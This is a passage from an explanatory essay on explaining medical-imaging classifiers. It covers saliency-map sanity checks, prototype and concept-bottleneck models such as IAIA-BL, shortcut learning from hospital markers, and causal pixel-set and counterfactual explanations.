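An earlier test avoids part of this problem by breaking the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat map each time. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have depended on that learning.

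Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed because their maps changed. Guided Backprop, which produces crisp, detailed pictures, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM to fix a weakness they acknowledged in their own method. The original method highlighted a coarse region over a cat, which did not show why the network called it a tiger cat. Guided Grad-CAM produced a sharper image that showed the stripes. The scrambling test indicated that much of this detail came from the photograph, not from anything the network had learned about cats.

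Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some methods still traced the shape of the object in the picture, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for genuine explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the verdict on particular methods, finding that the outcome of weight scrambling depends on the images and the task. Guided Backprop also passed when the researchers built tasks in which one of several objects determined the answer.

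Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. To pass, a map had to change as much after scrambling as maps typically differ between two patients. Of eight methods, five failed on images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and two on images of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided Backprop also passed on both, contrary to the 2018 result.

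They also compared how well each method located the disease. In the scores below, each pixel of the map counts as a guess, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Weight scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 | failed on both |
| Worst heat map method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 | failed on pneumothorax, passed on pneumonia |
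| Average of earlier patients' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 | not applicable |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 | not tested |

The average outline involves no model and ignores the new patient's image, yet XRAI was the only heat map that located pneumothorax significantly better and the only one that beat it on pneumonia. XRAI also failed the scrambling test on both diseases, so the heat map that best located the disease was among the least sensitive to what the network had learned. Networks trained to locate the disease did better than every heat map, so Arun and colleagues recommend a detector or a segmentation network for finding the location.

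They also trained the same network design twice and found that the two versions often gave quite different maps for the same patient. As they acknowledge, two networks need not rely on the same features, so both maps could be faithful. But a patient who was given one map as the reason for her recall might have been given a different one if the engineers had retrained the network.

### Mammograms and newer models

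Recent results for mammograms are no better. Pesapane and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the radiologist's box 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time for two variants. The figures were almost the same for cancers that the model had correctly detected.

Saliency maps can be less accurate for women with dense breasts. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and can hide them. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested three types of network on 1,345 film mammograms with cancer. The hottest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of the images of less dense breasts but only 44% of the images of dense breasts.

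Much of the gap arose because cancers in the dense breasts were more often calcifications (58.7% against 31.8%), which are hard for heat maps to highlight. The heat contrast between lesion and background was about 3.5 times lower for calcifications than for masses. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type and other differences, Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, though this difference was not statistically significant once he corrected for the number of tests.

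The networks may be part of the cause. When Jaheen filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue, the cancer score fell less in dense breasts, which suggests the networks relied less on the lesion there. With scrambled weights, the gap in Grad-CAM's maps disappeared.

Newer systems combine an image network with a language model, so a doctor can ask about an X-ray and get an answer in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered chest X-rays one small patch at a time to see which patches affected the answers of several such models. In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each patch, tended slightly to favour the patches that affected the answers less. No mapping method put more than 22% of its highlighting inside the radiologist's outline.

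Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM passed the location checks in the same study, but to pass they only had to do better on the real outlines than on shuffled ones. For one of them, the hottest point was inside the outline in only 37.5% of cases, and about 21% of the heat fell inside it.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoided the ambiguity in Saporta and colleagues' study. They kept only cases in which editing the disease out of the annotated region flipped the model's correct answer, while editing the rest of the image did not. This showed that the model depended on the region, so a map that misses it fails to show what the model relied on. They tested 11 methods of producing these maps on six models, and none was reliable. Grad-CAM's average overlap with the annotated region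 was 34% on one dataset and 9% on another. One method captured 99.9% of the annotated area on the first dataset, but only 39% of what it marked was relevant.

Xiong and colleagues propose an alternative, MedFocus, which blacks out one named anatomical part at a time, such as the left lung, and reports the part that matters most to the answer. It raised the overlap to 54% on the first dataset but only to 15% on the second. MedFocus's list of anatomical parts came from the first dataset, which may explain some of its advantage there.

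### Whether the model used the lesion

Critics of the location view object that a heat map can overlap well with a lesion without being faithful to the model. The average outline that Arun and colleagues tested scored well at locating pneumonia without using a model.

Poor overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023) applied Grad-CAM to four mammography systems, using images from 191 Finnish women with cancer and 191 without. The median overlap between the areas it highlighted and the lesions ranged from 4.2% to 38.0%, and the most accurate system had the lowest overlap. They inferred that the best systems use large areas of the breast instead of the lesion alone.

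That is possible, and Pesapane and colleagues agree that tissue outside a lesion can legitimately support a prediction, especially of cancer years ahead. But all four systems performed poorly on these images, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.69, so they are weak evidence about how a good system works. Grad-CAM may also have highlighted the wrong areas.

Defenders can reply that the mark is meant to direct the radiologist's eye and does not have to explain the model. It only has to be right about the breast, and researchers can test that directly. Taib and colleagues did so with Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which scores each lesion it marks. They ran it on mammograms of 1,200 breasts from the tests that Britain's screening programme uses to check its readers, and compared its results with those of 1,258 of the readers.

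| | AUC for picking out breasts with cancer | AUC when the mark must also be on the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Human readers (average) | 0.878 | 0.851 |

At the threshold that Lunit recommends, the software correctly marked and flagged 287 of 328 cancers. The small drop in AUC shows that it seldom flagged the correct breast because of the wrong spot. However, Lunit paid for the study, although it had no part in producing it. The researchers also ignored any extra marks away from the known lesion in breasts with cancer, so the results don't show how often a radiologist would have to dismiss a stray mark.

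This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up part of what people wanted from an explanation. A well-placed mark helps show a patient what in her breast is abnormal, but it doesn't help a radiologist understand why the model gave its score.

Other defenders still want heat maps to explain the model, and some evidence supports them. In Jaheen's study, removing the hottest pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the coolest ones in 94 to 99% of images. The maps therefore carried information about the classifiers, even though Grad-CAM's hottest point missed the cancer about half the time.

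A map showing which parts of the image affected the score may be enough for engineers looking for faults. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces such maps, to identify bias in a set of training images. If a map highlights a hospital's marker, an engineer can remove the marker and see whether the score changes.

### Where without why

A mark in the right place doesn't explain why the region looks malignant. Suppose the mark on the 58-year-old's mammogram falls on a smooth, round lump that the radiologist has already noticed and taken for a cyst. The software may have responded to a slight irregularity in its margin that the radiologist overlooked, or it may have scored a harmless cyst too highly. She can look at the lump again, but the mark gives her no new evidence about it.

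Defenders of this view answer that explaining why the marked area is suspicious is the radiologist's job, and that she does it better than any software. This is a good answer when she has overlooked a lesion, because she will probably recognise it once she sees it. It is much weaker when she saw the lesion and judged it harmless, because she and the software then disagree about what it looks like, not where it is. To settle that disagreement, she would need to know which of the lesion's features raised the score, such as its margin, shape or density.

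## The view that the model must reason in radiologists' own terms

Some researchers propose building classifiers that first identify margins, shapes and calcifications, then calculate the score from those features. A radiologist could then see which feature raised the score and find the step she disagrees with. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for such models.

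### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it imitated the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. Babic and colleagues later gave the same reason. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

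This objection works against an explanation that is a second model imitating the first, but some explanations describe only part of a calculation. "Blacking out this spot lowers the score from 91 to 40" can be entirely true of a classifier, though it could not replace the classifier. A bad explanation also doesn't make the original model untrustworthy, since a trial like MASAI gives grounds for trust that don't depend on explanations.

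Rudin's next, stronger point is that an imitation can match every output of the original model and still rely on the wrong features. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, an imitation of a mammography network might rely on a spiculated margin when the network responded to something that often accompanies one. Checking how often the two models agree would not reveal the mistake.

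Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires a black box. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results led her team to correct the data and improve the predictions. She argues that many models usually predict about equally well on a finite dataset. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and she reasons that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

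That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task. Rudin's best examples also come from tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, not from raw pixels. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She suggests copying the way experts explain pictures to each other, by pointing to a part and saying what it resembles.

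She therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that the first rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful systems.

### How IAIA-BL classifies a mass

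Rudin and her Duke colleagues then built such a model for mammograms. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that compares a breast mass with prototypes, which are stored patches of training images. A radiologist first marks the mass, since the network doesn't search for cancer itself. The network then processes that region and its surroundings in five steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn the region into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with 512 numbers describing each position.
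2. The model compares every position with 11 prototypes. Four show circumscribed margins, three indistinct margins and four spiculated margins.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives one score for each type of margin.
5. A weighted sum of the three margin scores gives the malignancy score.

The similarity between a position and a prototype is

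$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between their two lists of 512 numbers and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the lists are identical. The closer the lists, the higher the similarity. The last step, with the published weights, is

$$m = -16\,y_{\text{circumscribed}} - 10\,y_{\text{indistinct}} + 6\,y_{\text{spiculated}}, \qquad P(\text{malignant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-155)/100}}$$

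Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and the lump on the 58-year-old's mammogram matches no prototype well, with every squared distance equal to 1. Every similarity is then about 0.7. In step 4, each prototype starts training with a weight of 1 for its own margin type and −1 for the others. If training left those weights unchanged, the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores would be −2.1, −3.5 and −2.1. Then $m$ would be 56 and the probability of malignancy would be 27%.

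Now suppose the edge of the lump closely matches the four spiculated prototypes, at a squared distance of 0.02. Those four similarities rise to about 3.9, and the margin scores become −14.9, −16.3 and 10.7. This raises $m$ to about 466 and the probability to 96%. Most of the increase comes from the other two scores, which fall because a close match with spicules also counts against a smooth or blurred edge.

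A radiologist can check the steps from the similarities onwards. For example, she might object to the weight of −10, since an indistinct margin can itself be a sign of cancer. An ordinary network would have no such number for her to check.

Training pulls each prototype towards the patches typical of its margin type, then replaces it with the nearest real patch so the screen can show an actual case. A radiologist also marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and training penalised the model for matching prototypes elsewhere. The team trained the malignancy step last and separately so the cancer labels could not distort the margin scores.

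### How well IAIA-BL performed

The dataset had 1,136 images of masses from 484 Duke patients. Barnett and colleagues left out 41 masses with microlobulated margins (edges with small, rounded bumps) because there were too few, and 579 with obscured margins because these usually require more images. The model therefore has no category for more than half of the masses in the dataset. The team used 75 of the 78 images in the test set to test malignancy.

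| | IAIA-BL | Earlier prototype network (ProtoPNet) | Uninterpretable network (VGG-16) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 | not measured |
| AUC for malignancy | 0.84 | not measured | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Share of strongest activation inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% (Grad-CAM) | not applicable |
| Share on the part of the margin a radiologist marked | 41% | 24% | 21% (Grad-CAM) | not applicable |

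The test used so few images that the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy AUC runs from 0.74 to 0.94, which is too wide to tell whether IAIA-BL is worse than VGG-16. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they worked on ordinary consumer monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities.

IAIA-BL also agreed more closely with the radiologist who labelled the margins than radiologists in earlier studies agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). That comparison is biased in the model's favour because it was trained on the same radiologist's labels.

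Barnett and colleagues point out that a better probability alone would seldom change what happens to a patient. Both 5% and 95% are above the 2% threshold for a biopsy, so a biopsy is recommended either way. They think a model must show its reasoning to be useful, but they left it to future reader studies to test whether radiologists do better with such a model.

The prototypes often covered a whole lesion, so the radiologist had to work out which part of the edge mattered. To address this, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *FPN-IAIA-BL*, built a version that compares images at several scales, with grids of up to 56 by 56 positions. Engineers can assign each prototype to a scale. Yang and colleagues also added images of tissue without lesions so that the model could learn what does not count as a margin.

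The new circumscribed and spiculated prototypes picked out small stretches of the margin, and the team's radiologists found them compelling. The indistinct prototypes often matched tissue outside the lesion, perhaps because healthy tissue also has soft boundaries. The average AUC for margin type fell to 0.88, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger network being harder to train.

### Predicting named findings first

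A concept bottleneck model takes a more direct route to radiologists' vocabulary. One part of the network predicts a list of named findings, or "concepts", and a second part predicts the diagnosis from that list alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{c}$ the predicted findings and $\hat{y}$ the predicted diagnosis. The list is the bottleneck, because everything the second part receives about the image has to pass through it.

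A clinician can correct an entry in the list and recalculate the diagnosis. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, give each finding a starting weight based on how often masses with and without it are malignant:

$$w = \text{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{present}) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{absent}), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

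Suppose 80% of spiculated masses and 30% of other masses are malignant. The weight for spiculation is then 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.23. If the model gives a mass a 0.2 chance of being spiculated and the total over all findings is −1, the predicted probability of cancer is 27%. A radiologist who can see the spicules changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the total by 0.8 × 2.23 to 0.78 and the probability to 69%.

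Such models need radiologists to label the findings in thousands of images, which is expensive. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes XpertXAI, a system that gets its labels by searching existing reports for phrases that radiologists have linked to each finding. Ma and Gilhuijs instead used labels for a few patients and the overall frequency of each finding in benign and malignant cases.

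They tested this on public mammograms, using test sets of 377 images of masses and 324 of calcifications. With findings labelled for 10% of the training patients, their model predicted the findings for masses with an average AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard concept bottleneck. For calcifications, the averages were 0.787 and 0.650. The model's AUCs for malignancy were 0.825 for masses and 0.767 for calcifications, close to those of an uninterpretable network.

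When Ma and Gilhuijs replaced every one of the model's wrong findings with the radiologists' label, the AUC for malignancy rose only from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses and from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications. Most of the remaining errors must have another cause. The listed findings may not be enough to separate benign from malignant, or the second part of the model may weigh them badly.

For lung nodules on CT scans, the same correction raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.903. But the "malignant" label came from radiologists' ratings of suspicion, not from biopsies, so radiologists' descriptions unsurprisingly predicted it well.

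Changing the findings can also test whether the diagnosis depends on them. Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) tried this in *CoPA* with a model that diagnoses skin lesions from seven findings. Its accuracy was 86%. Correcting one wrong finding raised it to 86.5%, and correcting two raised it to 87.1%. Falsifying one correct finding lowered it to 83.6%, and falsifying two lowered it to 82.8%. They interpret this as heavy reliance on the findings, but the effect is small, and the diagnosis usually stayed the same when a finding was falsified.

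Naming the findings can make a mistake easy to spot. *MVP-CBM* (2025) compares two models on a benign mammogram. One classified it as malignant and put most weight on irregular calcifications, which a radiologist could see were not in the image. The other correctly classified it as benign, based on well-defined borders and "high density". The borders are a good reason, but radiologists tend to associate a high-density mass with cancer. So a model can give a correct answer in medical terms and still use one of them in a way most radiologists would not.

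### Patches that match only inside the network

Prototype models have a related weakness. IAIA-BL can display two patches side by side with a similarity score, but it doesn't show how they are similar. The score comes from 512 unlabelled numbers, which may be similar because both patches contain spicules, or because both have the same grain or brightness. Each position in the grid also draws on a wider area of the image than the patch on the screen.

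The Duke team ran into this problem when they first applied ProtoPNet, a prototype network that had worked well on photographs of birds. It compared image patches as its designers intended and classified margins accurately, but it often used patches with no medical relevance. In the final comparison, only about half of its strongest activation fell inside the lesion.

Penalising irrelevant matches raised that share to 94% in IAIA-BL. But only 41% fell on the part of the margin the radiologist had marked, so much of the matching still depended on other parts of the lesion.

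Barnett and colleagues reply that a radiologist can see a bad match and overrule it, and that experts can remove bad prototypes before anyone uses the model. These checks help when the patches look different, but not when both patches contain spicules and the network matched them on their grain. In that case, the similarity score accurately reflects the network's calculation, but the label "spiculated" is only a plausible account of what the score measures.

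### Hidden information in the findings

Concept bottlenecks can fail in a similar way, through what researchers call leakage. The first part of the model usually passes on probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose it gives 0.9 for spiculated masses from a hospital where most patients had cancer, and 0.8 for equally spiculated masses from another hospital. Both values mean "spiculated", so the findings look accurate. But the second part can learn to treat 0.9 as a much stronger sign of cancer than 0.8, so the diagnosis depends on the hospital even though the stated reason is spiculation.

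*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where $C$ is the true finding, $\hat{C}$ the model's value for it, $Y$ the diagnosis, and $I$ the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. In words, the predicted finding reveals more about the diagnosis than the true finding does. Leakage can also run between findings, when the value for one gives away information about another.

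Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true findings and another on the predicted ones. If the second predicts the label better, the predicted findings contain information about the label that the true findings don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that in tests on everyday photographs, one existing type of model leaked strongly, while a new design showed no sign of leakage.

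A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model based its answer on the findings. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts, so nothing leaked through them.

Some of Ma and Gilhuijs's results look like leakage, though they did not set out to measure it. Averaged over tests in which 0 to 20% of the training patients had labelled findings, the standard concept bottleneck predicted the findings for masses with an AUC of 0.585, not much better than guessing. Yet its AUC for malignancy was 0.819, almost the same as the 0.825 of their own model, which predicted the findings much more accurately. Unless the standard model's malignancy predictions relied almost entirely on a few well-predicted findings, the values it assigned to the findings must have contained information about cancer that the findings'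 names did not describe.

Engineers can reduce leakage by training the two parts separately, as the Duke team did with malignancy. Training then no longer rewards putting cancer information in the margin scores, but IAIA-BL still passes on continuous scores that could contain more than the margin type. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes another remedy, adding unnamed concepts to the bottleneck. These hold the additional information, but a radiologist can't read them.

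### Signs that radiologists have no name for

Leakage can help a model because named findings may leave out something useful. IAIA-BL predicts malignancy from three types of margin and ignores everything else in the image, including calcifications and distortion. AsymMirai estimates the risk of future cancer from differences between the two breasts, which a margin score could not capture.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may have done slightly better at predicting malignancy by using "confounding information", such as the patient's age, which a network could infer from the density of normal tissue. Age is a true predictor, unlike a hospital's marker, because older women have a higher risk of breast cancer. But it doesn't show what a particular mass is, and a radiologist who already knows the patient's age gains nothing from having it in the score. Restricting a model to the accepted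 vocabulary excludes both age and the hospital's marker.

Rudin answers that an interpretable model could find the same hidden pattern if researchers made it flexible enough. For example, a prototype network could store patches that radiologists have never grouped together. That might well work, but the network's reasons would no longer be in radiologists' own terms. Someone would first have to find out what the patches had in common and whether it had anything to do with cancer.

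### Grote's criticism

In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote defends this approach with conditions. He distinguishes a strong version, which uses simple models such as decision trees, from a moderate one, which combines a deep network with parts that people can interpret. He doubts that the strong version can match deep networks on medical images. IAIA-BL is his example of the moderate version, and he prefers it to heat maps because it is closer to how clinicians reason.

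His practical objection is that nobody has shown that comparing cases gives developers better control over a model or leads to fewer diagnostic errors. He also asks how demanding the method becomes with many diseases, and whether it can work where doctors don't yet know what the signs are. He adds that it is unclear how well IAIA-BL performs against unconstrained networks. Barnett and colleagues did compare it with VGG-16, but that is a single, older network and the test was small.

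Grote's conceptual objection concerns the line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. He asks what difference it makes to faithfulness whether engineers build an attention map into the last layers of a deep network or place it on top. It matters in IAIA-BL because the malignancy score is a sum of similarities to prototypes, so removing the prototypes would leave no score, whereas removing a Grad-CAM map would not change the score. But the convolutional layers that produce the 512 numbers are as unreadable as any others, so IAIA-BL is interpretable only from the comparison onwards.

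*No silver bullet* objects that the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even simple models, such as decision trees, need explanations. It is more useful for a radiologist to know which of a model's steps she can check than whether the model is interpretable.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Babic and colleagues expect that requiring explainable models would rule out the most accurate image readers. But Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* sides with Babic and colleagues, holding that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

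Grote thinks it is an empirical question whether constraining a model makes it less accurate, and that new models could settle it either way. He notes that many top-scoring medical models score higher partly because of quirks in the benchmark data, so a constrained model with a lower score might be more reliable at a new hospital. If there is a real trade-off, he would accept some loss of accuracy for a model whose behaviour is stable and reasonably well understood. That preference is easier to defend if constrained models really are more stable, but neither Duke study tested its model at another hospital.

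The evidence from mammography is mixed on whether interpretable models are as accurate as uninterpretable ones. IAIA-BL matched VGG-16 at classifying margins and may have been slightly worse at predicting malignancy. Its multi-scale successor was clearly less accurate than either, while Ma and Gilhuijs's interpretable model came close to their uninterpretable network. All of these models classify lesions that someone has already found. Products such as Transpara search whole examinations, most of which contain no cancer, and may compare them with earlier ones.

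Under Rudin's stricter rule, these models would therefore not yet justify taking a screening product off the market, because none of them does the same job. Her weaker proposal would be more useful here, because it would require manufacturers to report how well an interpretable model performs on their own task and data. Hospitals would then know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing such a model.

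## The view that a reason is whatever would have changed the answer

According to the causal view, a feature of an X-ray is a reason for the classifier's output only if changing the feature would change the output. A radiologist who sees the word "spiculated" beside a score of 91 can't tell whether the spicules raised the score. One way to find out is to edit them out of the image and run the classifier again. If the score stays at 91, then on this view the spicules weren't a reason for it, even if they look suspicious.

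Supporters want explanations that an experiment could prove wrong. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, cited in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026), reply to London that explanations of medical AI should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. The best-known examples are studies of classifiers that relied on shortcuts.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used another 3,807 images, from Indiana, only for testing. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

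| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the mixture than on either hospital alone. Most of the sick patients in the mixture came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH, so a network could largely separate the two groups just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient more likely to be sick than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

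To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear.

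Heat maps suggested that the network recognised the hospital partly from a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, because in a sample of NIH images, on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

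### COVID-19 and the marker

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) altered individual images. They copied the design of several networks that other researchers had reported to detect COVID-19 accurately. The positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

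On X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half its predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative patient's odds as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, also multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

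These results also challenge the view that tested accuracy is enough. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over from one dataset to the other. A network could therefore pass a test at a new hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients. But their study was an audit, which London and Ghassemi also recommend, and it doesn't show that a radiologist needs an explanation for each patient.

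Removing shortcuts is difficult. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still picked up differences between sources after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs. But better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect shortcuts in a dataset. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

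### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the answer

Swapping a marker tests whether it affects the answer, but someone has to suspect the marker first. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define an explanation more generally, using the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. They treat each pixel as a possible cause and the classifier's answer as the effect. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the answer the same.

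In practice, a program tests this by masking, which means covering part of the image with a fixed value such as black. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define two kinds of set. Let $N(x)$ be the classifier's answer for image $x$, $x_S$ the image with everything except the pixels in $S$ masked, and $x_{-S}$ the image with only $S$ masked. Then

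$$S \text{ is sufficient if } N(x_S) = N(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } N(x_{-S}) \neq N(x)$$

In both cases, $S$ must also be minimal, so that no smaller part of it would do.

Suppose a classifier scores a mammogram by adding up points from four regions, and answers "cancer" at 70 points or more. Region A contains a mass and adds 50 points. Region B contains calcifications and adds 25. Region C contains the hospital's metal marker and also adds 25, because the classifier has learned a shortcut. Region D is ordinary tissue and adds nothing.

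| Visible regions | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100 | cancer |
| A, B | 75 | cancer |
| A, C | 75 | cancer |
| A | 50 | no cancer |
| B, C, D | 50 | no cancer |
| A, C, D | 75 | cancer |
| A, B, D | 75 | cancer |
| A, D | 50 | no cancer |

The smallest sufficient sets are A with B, and A with C. Region A is necessary, because masking it changes the answer, but it isn't sufficient alone. Neither B (the calcifications) nor C (the marker) is necessary, because each makes up for the loss of the other, but masking both changes the answer.

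The simple version of the causal view therefore counts neither B nor C as a reason, because changing either one alone doesn't change the answer. Actual causality avoids this mistake by treating B and C together as a cause, and each of them as part of that cause.

The example also has two equally correct explanations. Chockler and Halpern accept this. A classifier might recognise a cat by its ears and nose, or by its tail and hind paws, and they think either is a good explanation. In the mammogram, however, the choice matters because a radiologist who sees only A and B gets a true and medically sensible explanation but doesn't learn that the marker could have replaced the calcifications. To catch the shortcut, the software would also have to look for other sufficient sets.

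A negative answer is harder to explain, and most mammograms are negative. Because tumours are rare, most images that share any given pixel value have no tumour, and that one pixel would almost count as an explanation of "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. The explanation would then cover the most likely tumour sites. They compare this to a radiologist who points to the most suspicious spot and explains why it is harmless.

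An image has far too many sets of pixels to test them all, so ReX, a tool that Kelly and Chockler build on, approximates the result. It divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination, and keeps the combinations that preserve the AI's answer. It then divides the surviving parts further, repeats the process with different random divisions, and uses the pixels that mattered most to build a small set that is sufficient for that answer.

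In a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough to produce the answer "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels changed the answer to a young newt. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient when the rest of the image is masked but not when more of it is visible. Kelly and Chockler don't claim that people find such sets easier to understand than other explanations.

### Generated counterfactual images

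A counterfactual is a version of the image changed just enough for the classifier to give a different answer. For a flagged mammogram, it shows how the breast would have to look for the flag to disappear.

Many methods create counterfactuals with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of generators in this way. One, $G$, turned COVID-negative X-rays into positive ones, and the other, $F$, did the reverse. To keep each new image close to the original, training also penalised the difference between an X-ray and the result of converting it there and back:

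$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

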